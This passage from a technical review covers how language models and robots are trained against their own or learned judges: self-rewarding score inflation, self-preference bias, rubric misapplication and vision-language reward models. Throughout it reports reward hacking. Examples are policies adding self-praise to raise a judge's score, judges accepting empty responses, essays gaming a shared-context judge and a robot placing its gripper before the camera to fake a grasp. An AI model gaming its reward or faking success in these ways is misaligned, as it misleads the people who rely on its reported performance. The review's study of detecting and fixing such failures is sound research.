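On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge seems to have helped. There is less evidence that it made the judge more accurate. On 170 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the self-rewarding version and 56.0% for the original model. With so few pairs, the standard error is almost 4 points, so these differences could easily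 be due to chance.

Training the judge also raised the scores it gave. Between the first and second rounds, the share of comparisons in which the meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score rose from 63% to 98%. After two rounds of judge training, the average score for answers from the original model had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7. The model writing those answers hadn't changed, so the rise is clear evidence of label drift. The higher scores also left less room at the top of the scale to distinguish good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds. They say the meta-judge's growing preference for whichever judgement came first hindered further improvement in the third.

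The answers can also become harder to tell apart. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Both sets of answers came from the same improving model, so the rejected ones improved too.

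Smaller gaps make ranking errors more common. Suppose repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge averages three of them. If two answers truly differ by 1 point, the judge will put them in the wrong order less than 1% of the time. If they differ by a ninth of a point, the error rate rises to about 39%, yet DPO initially weights these pairs as heavily as those that differ by 1 point.

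Wang and colleagues also show that when the model's internal representations of the two answers are nearly the same, the updates that make one answer more likely and the other less likely almost cancel out. In their experiment, this slowed progress but did not cause a collapse. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth. The score on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, peaked at 9.4% in the third round and then fell to 8.8%, a change within the margin of error.

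Their remedy takes rejected answers from the original model when those score lower, and chosen answers from a temporary, further-trained model when those score higher. This reached a win rate of 29.4% in two rounds, with a similar amount of computing. Using only the old rejected answers reached 29.1% in four rounds, so most of the benefit probably came from those answers. The remedy keeps the pairs distinct but doesn't correct the judge. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, a short old answer and a long new one will form a distinct pair because of their length rather than their quality.

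### Whether models prefer their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good answers by others. It matters when the candidate answers come from several models, or when a builder uses the judge to decide whether the new policy is better than a competitor. It can't distort an ordinary round of self-rewarding, because one model writes all the candidates.

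Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by each other. They showed each pair of summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence in its own. If two models agreed about the quality of their summaries, their averages would add up to 1. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.6 against GPT-4's, the total would be 1.3. The total exceeded 1 for each pair of models, which is evidence of bias regardless of which summaries were better.

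The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the versions that recognised their own work better also preferred it more strongly. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own when the team swapped the labels showing who had written each one.

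Panickssery and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their comparisons generally, which could have affected both measures.

A strong model may sometimes prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for this by subtracting a more trusted judgement of the same answers from the model's own. For example, if a model prefers its own answer in 70% of comparisons and the trusted judges prefer it in 60%, the measured bias is 10 percentage points.

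That control can mistake poor judgement for bias. Suppose a model's answers deserve to win only 20% of comparisons, and the model can't tell which answers are better. If it guesses, it will choose its own answers half the time and seem to have a 30-point bias toward itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer to the same question from another model. They then calculate

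excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer).

If a judge picks its own wrong answer 45% of the time and another model's wrong answer 40% of the time, only 5 percentage points come from self-preference. The other 40 come from the judge's difficulty with the question.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. But some bias remained, especially in larger models. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.3-70B picked its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers, though this result is based on only 58 questions.

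Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary tests, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than they chose inferior summaries by other models. This weakens the case that models favour their own bad work because they recognise it, though the smallest of these samples had only 59 summaries.

Another control keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the team measured

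answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model.

If GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answer second and the other judges give that answer an average rank of 3.5, the bias is +1.5 places. Because every judge ranks the same answer, writing a good answer doesn't by itself make a model look biased toward its own work.

The average bias was +1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Random error can't easily explain this, because a judge that ranked at random would put its own answer near the middle on average, which would help weak models but hurt strong ones. The bias was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

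The result shows a preference but not its cause. A model that favours caution may write cautious answers and rank other cautious answers highly, without recognising its own. Revealing the authors' names reduced the bias by about 0.09 places. If the bias came simply from models recognising their own answers, it should have increased. These measurements also don't show that the outside judges ranked the answers correctly.

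If a model misjudges its own answers because it prefers familiar writing, a judge from another model family can help. But if the model can't tell good answers from bad ones, the new judge also needs to be more capable at the task.

### Refining work against one's own score

A model can also learn to get higher scores from its own judge without any change to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave 23 college application essays to a model that acted as both editor and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay out of 10 and gave feedback, and the editor rewrote it. Three human annotators, who saw none of the earlier drafts, scored each version with the same rubric.

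When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without its history, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore depended on what the judge had read as well as on the model. When the editor and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them saw more drafts than either did in the shortest shared history. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

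GPT-4 had the same problem to a lesser extent, and human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are old, and 23 essays is a small sample, so the exact conditions may not carry over. But hiding the editing history from the judge takes very little effort.

Later work found a similar pattern when training changes the model's weights. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added one known bias at a time to a judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. On both datasets, training with the self-praise-biased judge eventually raised that judge's reward while a clean reward fell or levelled off. Two of the eight combinations of dataset and bias produced no reward hacking. The paper suggests the behaviour those biases favoured was too rare for training to find, which fits Egashira and colleagues'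 results with rare phrases.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent, also warns that a policy can raise a judge's score by adding self-praise to its output. The report's models get part of their training reward from a rule-based checker, which self-praise can't influence.

Some judges approve even empty or formulaic text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten such responses. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them an average of 51.4% of the time, and Claude 4 accepted them 0.7% of the time. The team then fine-tuned two judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. This cut the average rate on the same questions to 0.1% or less, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. This shows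 that builders can repair a known weakness, but it doesn't rule out others.

### Telling a bad judge from a bad rubric

When a model's scores rise but the quality of its answers falls, the judge may be applying the rubric badly, or the rubric may reward the wrong things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. Its judges were separate models rather than copies of the model being trained, but a self-judge that misapplies a rubric would create the same problem.

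The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the judge credited. For example, the list for a question about ibuprofen might give 3 points for both stating the dose and warning about stomach bleeding, and 2 points for saying when to see a doctor. If the judge credits only the first criterion, the reward is 3/5.

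The two training judges were GPT-4o-mini, which was relatively weak, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but was not used in training. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medical | Strong judge, science |
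|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of newly credited criteria | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −1.65 | −0.95 | −0.31 |

Before training, the weak medical judge agreed with the panel on about five in six of all criteria for the original model's answers. By the end, nearly two-thirds of its new credits were wrong, but this figure covers only what training had just changed. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same increase of about 25 points in medicine.

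The share of credits that are wrong can rise without an increase in wrong credits, since genuine improvements may become rarer as training continues. But other measurements also suggest exploitation. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

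The judges made three main kinds of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave the ibuprofen dose without the warning. In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer had left out or only implied. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that combine several requirements would be a sensible fix, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it.

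The team did find a warning sign that doesn't require outside judges. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the team measures how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. It closely tracked the panel's reward in all four runs, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Because the measure depends on the policy's own probabilities, it can help researchers decide when to call in outside judges but can't replace them.

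To test the rubric itself, the team removed it but kept the strong judges. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On the 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

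The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. An answer about ibuprofen could meet every criterion in the example above and then add a false claim about antibiotics. Even a perfect judge would give it full marks, because the rubric doesn't cover the false claim. During training, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

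The panel could be wrong too, and the team trained only one policy for each combination of judge and subject. But model judges often favour longer answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter, original answers is unlikely to be a simple length bias. The findings are good evidence that a better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric.

A builder can run the same two comparisons on a sample of answers. If a stronger judge with the same rubric rejects many of the credits the training judge gave, the training judge needs replacing or the criteria need clearer wording. If the stronger judge confirms the credits but picks the old answers over the new ones when judging without the rubric, the rubric needs changing, for example by adding penalties for false claims and padding. Doctors or other experts should also check some of the answers, because strong model judges can share mistakes.

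### Choosing a judge

A builder first has to decide whether to freeze the judge or update it along with the policy. Updating can improve the judge, as when its agreement with humans rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, but it can also inflate scores, as in Meta-Rewarding. Freezing the judge prevents that kind of drift, but the policy can still exploit it. GPT-4o-mini stayed fixed and still wrongly credited more and more answers.

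A reasonable compromise is to keep the judge fixed during a round and, before using a new version, test it on saved answers that people have already ranked. A new judge that gives those answers higher scores but ranks them no more accurately has only become more generous. A judge that passes may still fail in training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a judge's accuracy on benchmarks may not predict how well it works as a reward, so the builder still needs a short pilot training run, as with any other verifier.

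The evidence on self-preference favours a judge from a different model family, especially for comparing the policy with other models. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels that span several families. But a separate judge isn't always better. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with outside judges, one with 6 billion parameters gave similar results and one with 13 billion gave clearly better ones. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, using a 34-billion-parameter reward model led to a win rate of 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% for the self-judge, perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers. The builder should compare candidate judges on the actual task, and choose a different family when their accuracy is similar.

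The last choice is between scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs. Scores can reveal a general rise or fall in quality if the judge stays fixed, but a 5-point scale produces many ties, and good answers soon cluster near the top. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests a more detailed scoring system or direct comparisons as possible solutions.

Comparisons avoid the ceiling, but they can depend on which answer comes first. In the news-summary experiments, reversing the order changed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. A judge prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes an instruction to ignore order and length, but it is safer to run each comparison in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes. Comparing every pair of seven answers this way takes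 42 judgements, while scoring each answer 11 times, as Meta-Rewarding did, takes 77.

Comparisons also become unreliable when the answers are very similar. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that asking a judge to choose between two plausible outputs added noise to training and slowed it down. And a comparison always has a winner, even if both answers are bad. A builder who trains on comparisons should therefore have a fixed judge or human experts score a sample of answers from each round to detect any fall in overall quality.

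## Labelling robot episodes without a human

A robot has to judge its own work through sensors and cameras, whereas a language model judging an essay has the full text. From one camera angle, a mug standing on the table can look as if it is in the gripper. Over the past decade, robots' graders have progressed from simple gripper tests to classifiers trained on images of successful outcomes, and then to large models that score a video of almost any task against a written instruction. The newer graders cover far more tasks, but they depend more on how an attempt looks, which a policy can change without doing the task.

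### From gripper tests to learned classifiers

The grasping robots described earlier checked the gap between their fingers and compared photographs of the bin before and after dropping the object. These tests suit grasping because a held object keeps the fingers apart. Draping a cloth or shelving a book produces no similar signal in the gripper. For such tasks, researchers had to attach sensors to the objects, such as accelerometers on a door, or train a classifier to recognise success in camera images.

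In the basic version, a user supplies images of successes and failures, and a neural network learns to estimate the probability that an image shows a success. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so an image rated 0.9 gives a reward of −0.1 and one rated 0.01 gives −4.6.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain how a policy exploits such a classifier by reaching states unlike any in its training images. Suppose those images show a mug on a coaster, next to the coaster and across the table. None shows the robot's arm covering the coaster, so the classifier's output for that view is more or less arbitrary. If the output is high, training will teach the robot to cover the coaster. A fixed set of failure images can prevent this only if it includes every state the robot might reach.

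People can make the same mistake when they have only one camera view. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, with rewards based on people's judgements of short video clips. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. More labels from the same camera might not have helped, because the fake grasp looked so similar to a real one.

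VICE, a method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with unfamiliar states by collecting new failure images throughout training. The user supplies only images of success. The classifier learns to tell these apart from images of the states that the current policy reaches, which all count as failures. In simplified form, with equal numbers of both, its rating for an image approaches

g / (g + b),

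where g is how common the image is among the success examples and b is how common it is among the policy's own images. If the policy starts covering the coaster, b rises for that view while g stays at zero, so the rating falls toward zero. A real success also becomes common among the policy's images, and VICE wrongly counts it as a failure. But it is common among the success examples too, so if the two frequencies match, its rating falls only to 0.5. The real success still earns more than the trick.

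According to Singh and colleagues, VICE typically needed about 50,000 success images for tasks with camera input, and millions of steps of interaction. They reduced both by reusing old experience and asking a person for a few labels during training. At regular intervals, the system picked the image that the classifier had rated most highly since the last query and asked the user whether it showed a success.

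Singh and colleagues found that asking the user about the images the classifier was least sure of, a common active learning method, worked poorly. They wanted to find false positives, and the false positives a policy learns to seek are the images the classifier rates highest. With 25 to 75 queries per run, the robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, place a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object in one to four hours of practice. But the user still judged camera images, so a trick like the 2017 one could have fooled them too.

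### Why false positives do more damage

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the effects of false positives and false negatives on a task in which a robot arm had to reach a target point. In some runs they randomly relabelled some failures as successes, and in others some successes as failures. The policy still learned the task with a very high false-negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false-positive rate rose.

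J, the measure from the section on verifiers, weights both error rates equally, regardless of how many labels each one corrupts. This matters when success is rare. Suppose a robot spends 20 of 1,000 time steps at the target. A false-negative rate of 10% removes 2 of its 20 correct rewards, while a false-positive rate of 10% adds 98 false ones, so only about a sixth of the rewards are correct. Even with a false-negative rate of 50%, a labeller with no false positives would give the robot 10 rewards, all of them correct.

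Lin and colleagues rewarded the robot only when its observation exactly matched the goal. Such a test has no false positives, but a real camera almost never produces the same image twice, so nearly every success would count as a failure. They got around this by relabelling attempts afterwards. If the robot had tried to push a rope into one shape and produced another, they could treat the second shape as the goal, so the attempt counted as an exact success. The method performed about as well as training with the true state of the objects.

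*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry when a robot acts on its labels without learning from them. In the simulated system, a planning model gives short commands to a second model that moves the arms, and a success detector decides when each command is complete. The team corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the detector's outputs. Errors at 10% slightly improved performance. At higher rates, false positives badly damaged performance, while false negatives had a moderate effect.

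After a false positive, the planner moves on with the previous step unfinished. It might tell the robot to put a cube in a cup when the cube is still on the table. A false negative usually only causes a delay, because the detector checks again a moment later. But Hu and colleagues point out that they drew each error independently. A real detector that misses a finished task in one image will probably miss it in the next, nearly identical one, so false negatives could be more harmful outside this experiment.

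### How often robots mislabel their episodes

Some tasks are hard to label even when the policy isn't exploiting the detector. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) tried to have a robot fold socks and train on its own successes. A scripted detector based on the sock's shape and area had false-positive and false-negative rates of around 20%. A classifier trained on 200 human demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled rollouts was still wrong about 15% of the time. One common failure was a sock folded twice into a Z, which is hard to recognise without depth information.

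Error rates of 20% matter more when the policy is weak. A policy trained on 250 demonstrations folded the sock about 30% of the time. In 100 attempts, the scripted detector would accept about 24 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures, so 37% of the new training examples would be failures.

The team gave up on socks and chose tasks with an obvious end point, such as hanging a roll of tape on a hook. A rule that checked the colour of certain pixels at the hook and whether the gripper had opened labelled episodes with almost no errors. Even with good labels, the gains on the tape task were modest. With 20 human demonstrations, the robot hung the tape in 44% of trials. Adding 40 of its own successes raised this to 55%, but a policy trained on 50 human demonstrations reached 80%. On a nut-insertion task, however, adding the robot's own successes raised the success rate from 44% to as much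 as 64%, while doubling the number of human demonstrations raised it to 53%.

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) studied which sensors could catch episodes that a robot had wrongly recorded as successes. A scripted controller performed two simulated tasks, passing a cube between two arms and inserting a peg into a socket. Random changes to friction and to the objects' positions caused some attempts to fail. A simple check based on the arms' movements then labelled each episode, and Bedi kept 500 episodes per task that the check had labelled successes. According to the simulator's record of the objects, 47.6% of these cube episodes and 31.8% of the peg episodes had actually failed.

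Bedi trained one detector on the speeds of the arm joints and another on the position and size of the object in the final camera image. On 150 episodes held back for testing, they caught these shares of the false successes:

| Task | Joint speeds | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

The joint-speed detector also rejected 19% of the real peg insertions. If these rates held for all 500 peg episodes, filtering with joint speeds would reduce the share of false successes from 32% to about 17%, and filtering with the camera to about 3%.

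The joint-speed figures are almost certainly too high for real robots. Bedi added no sensor noise, and the detector relied on differences that were sometimes as small as one part in a thousand. In the cube task, the failures also changed the load on the arm. The peg controller knew the peg's true position and adjusted to it, which left a trace in the arm's movement that another policy might not leave. Bedi therefore treats the 97% and 65% as upper limits. The camera did better here, but its view was clean and each task had only one or two common types of failure.

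### Vision-language reward models

Building a separate detector for each task doesn't scale to robots that follow open-ended instructions. A vision-language reward model instead takes a video and a written instruction and estimates how well the robot carried it out. A recent example is Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which is built on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. It reads eight frames and predicts the robot's progress and the probability of success in each frame.

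Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million episodes from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. For an expert demonstration, the progress target rises steadily from 0 to 1. Failed attempts are harder to score because a robot may get halfway and then drop the object. Robometer therefore also learns to choose the better of two videos. Some of these pairs match a success with a failure. Others include a video played partly in reverse, which looks like a robot undoing its work, or a video of a different task, for which the progress target is zero.

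The last kind of pair should teach the model to take the instruction into account. But a video of a different task usually shows a different action or scene, so the model may be able to reject it without learning to tell one drawer from another in the same cabinet. The next experiment tested whether the model could make that distinction.

### When success and failure rise together

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. They counted a failed rollout as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. They measured the drawers using simulator information that the reward models never received.

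The initial policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Luo and colleagues trained one set of copies using Robometer's success probability for the last frame as the reward. A second set trained on scores from RoboReward-8B, another vision-language model, which rates rollouts from 1 to 5. A control group received the true reward, which was how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run used 5,040 rollouts, and the team tested every trained policy on the same 512 simulated episodes.

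They also ran some of the policies on a real Franka robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The table gives the simulator results as changes in percentage points and the robot results as success and failure rates.

| Training reward | Success, simulator | Wrong object, simulator | Success, robot | Wrong object, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% at start | 14.1% at start | 10.8% | 8.3% |
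| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | – | – |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate, but wrong-object failures rose by about as much, so a builder who looked only at the success rate would have wrongly concluded that the training worked. The control shows that learning the task did not require this increase in failures. Across the five runs with each reward, Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the true reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. Three further runs with each reward gave a similar result.

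The wrong-object figure excludes rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers. Counting these too, Luo and colleagues found that the share of rollouts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points after training with Robometer and by 5.0 points after training with the true reward. The training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend, which combines its progress and success predictions, also increased wrong-object failures, by 11.1 points.

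On the real robot, the policies trained with Robometer and those trained with true completion differed by 14.2 points, with an interval of about 4 to 25. The size of the effect is uncertain, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in at least 9 of its 40 trials, while the three control policies each did so in at most 5.

### Which failures training makes more common

The explanation uses the formula from the section on voting, which multiplies the probability of each rollout by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Here r is the reward model's score, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Suppose successes score 0.80, wrong-object failures 0.75 and all other failures 0.20, and β is 0.5:

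| Outcome | Initial share | Score | e^(score/0.5) | Share × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

Wrong-object failures increase from 14% to 25% even though the reward model correctly scores them below successes. They increase because most other rollouts score much lower.

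For gentle training, where β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share of an outcome is then approximately

initial share × [1 + (its mean score − mean score of all rollouts) / β].

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its score is above the average for all rollouts, which is 0.38 in this example. Luo and colleagues call this reweighting "the tilt". In their experiment, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

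The order of the top two scores matters more as β falls and training becomes stronger. In the example, lowering β to 0.1 produces 66% successes and 33% wrong-object failures, and the share of successes approaches 100% as β falls further. If the two scores were swapped, so that wrong-object failures scored 0.80 and successes 0.75, success would still rise to 31% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.01 it would fall to about 1%, with wrong-object failures making up the rest. A builder therefore can't tell from an early rise in success which of the two outcomes scores higher.

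Luo and colleagues saw a collapse of this kind in a simpler setup, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steered the policy. In one drawer run with GRPO, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53.

The formula only reweights behaviour the initial policy already shows, but full training can also create new behaviour. For the main Robometer runs, the formula predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, and the actual rise was about 10 points. When the reward was instead a classifier trained on the simulator's labels, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, about twice the actual gain. It is more useful for predicting which outcomes will become more common than for predicting by how much.

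### A prediction made before training

The team worked out its explanation for the Robometer drawer runs after seeing the results, so it needed a new test. In the new task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by position rather than colour. If training made it favour one position, it would more often stack whichever cube was there, so decoy stacks competed directly with target stacks. The relevant comparison was therefore between these two outcomes, not between decoy stacks and the average rollout.

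Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used. When the decoy was almost the same red and stood in that position, decoy stacks had an average score of 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that decoy stacks would increase, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. Training on the true outcome eliminated decoy stacks.

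They also predicted no increase in two other arrangements. One swapped the cubes, which put the target in the favoured position. The other used both near-red and blue decoys in training, where Robometer's low scores for blue decoys outweighed its preference for the second position. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero in both cases. Poor judgement of cubes in general does not easily explain all three results, since the same model with the same task either helped or did harm depending on where the cubes stood.

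### How a good overall score hides the problem

Before training, Robometer looked accurate by a standard measure, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the initial policy's 512 drawer rollouts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

Those rollouts contained 424 failures, of which only 72 were wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC is an average of the figures for each type of failure, weighted by how common it is:

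(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Robometer was good at telling successes from attempts that had achieved little, but barely better than chance at telling successes from wrong-object failures. Because of the weighting, this weakness is almost invisible in the overall AUROC, which would still have been about 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success.

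Calculating the AUROC separately for wrong-object failures exposes this weakness, but that AUROC doesn't predict the effect of training well. Across the simpler drawer runs with Robometer, its correlation with the change in wrong-object failures was only 0.10. The gap between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean had a correlation of 0.80 with that change.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named. They rescored the same videos with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer". Rollouts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). With the instruction "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero. Robometer had recognised the type of action but not the object.

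### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Stopping training earlier would only limit the damage, because wrong-object failures grew along with success from the first checkpoint. Luo and colleagues instead edited the video after each simulated rollout. They returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the frames again and gave the new video to Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new video showed it closed, so the robot appeared to have achieved nothing.

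On the drawer task, this reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward. In the cube arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, there were no longer any decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and the success rates were almost the same.

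The improvement came from resetting the objects, since rendering the video again without moving anything did not help. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm made the drawer policy worse. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved more than 1 mm, so the rule rejected nearly every good example.

The method needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't relabel ordinary videos from a real robot. It also hides side effects. If a robot opens the right drawer and knocks over a glass, the reward model's input still shows the glass standing. A builder who cares about such damage needs to measure it separately.

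### Robots that improved from their own labels

Even with these problems, robots have improved by grading themselves. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a model on demonstrations to do two things: choose actions, and predict how many steps remained until the goal. A frozen copy then graded the robot's practice. If d is the predicted number of steps remaining, the reward for each action is

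d before the action − d after the action,

and on real robots an episode counted as a success once d fell below a small threshold. If d falls from 40 to 25, then rises to 40 when the robot drops the object, the rewards of +15 and −15 cancel out (before discounting). The robot therefore gains little by repeatedly making progress and undoing it. It could still earn reward by reaching a state that the frozen copy mistakes for the goal.

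On LanguageTable, a tabletop task, self-practice equal to 10% of the original robot time raised success from 45% to 75%. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. A person watched several robots at once and could end an episode if something went wrong, so the process wasn't fully autonomous.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for directly comparing a robot's labels with human ones. A real robot arm practised eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that the end of one task could be the start of another. GPT-5.6 Terra compared images from before and after each attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. This judgement was the reward, and it also determined which tasks the robot practised more. The large model that controlled the arm stayed fixed, and training adjusted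 only a small policy that corrected the arm's movements.

People regularly scored 20 rollouts per task that the team kept out of the training data. Averaged over five runs, the human-assessed success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. The robot's own labels gave a final rate of 70.4%. In one six-hour run, the robot completed 456 episodes and needed a person to rearrange the objects 30 times.

The human assessment is strong evidence that the robot improved. The close agreement between the two averages is weaker evidence that individual labels were correct, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out, and the averages come from different episodes. Fang and colleagues also checked GPT-5.6 Terra on 100 image pairs labelled by people and found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

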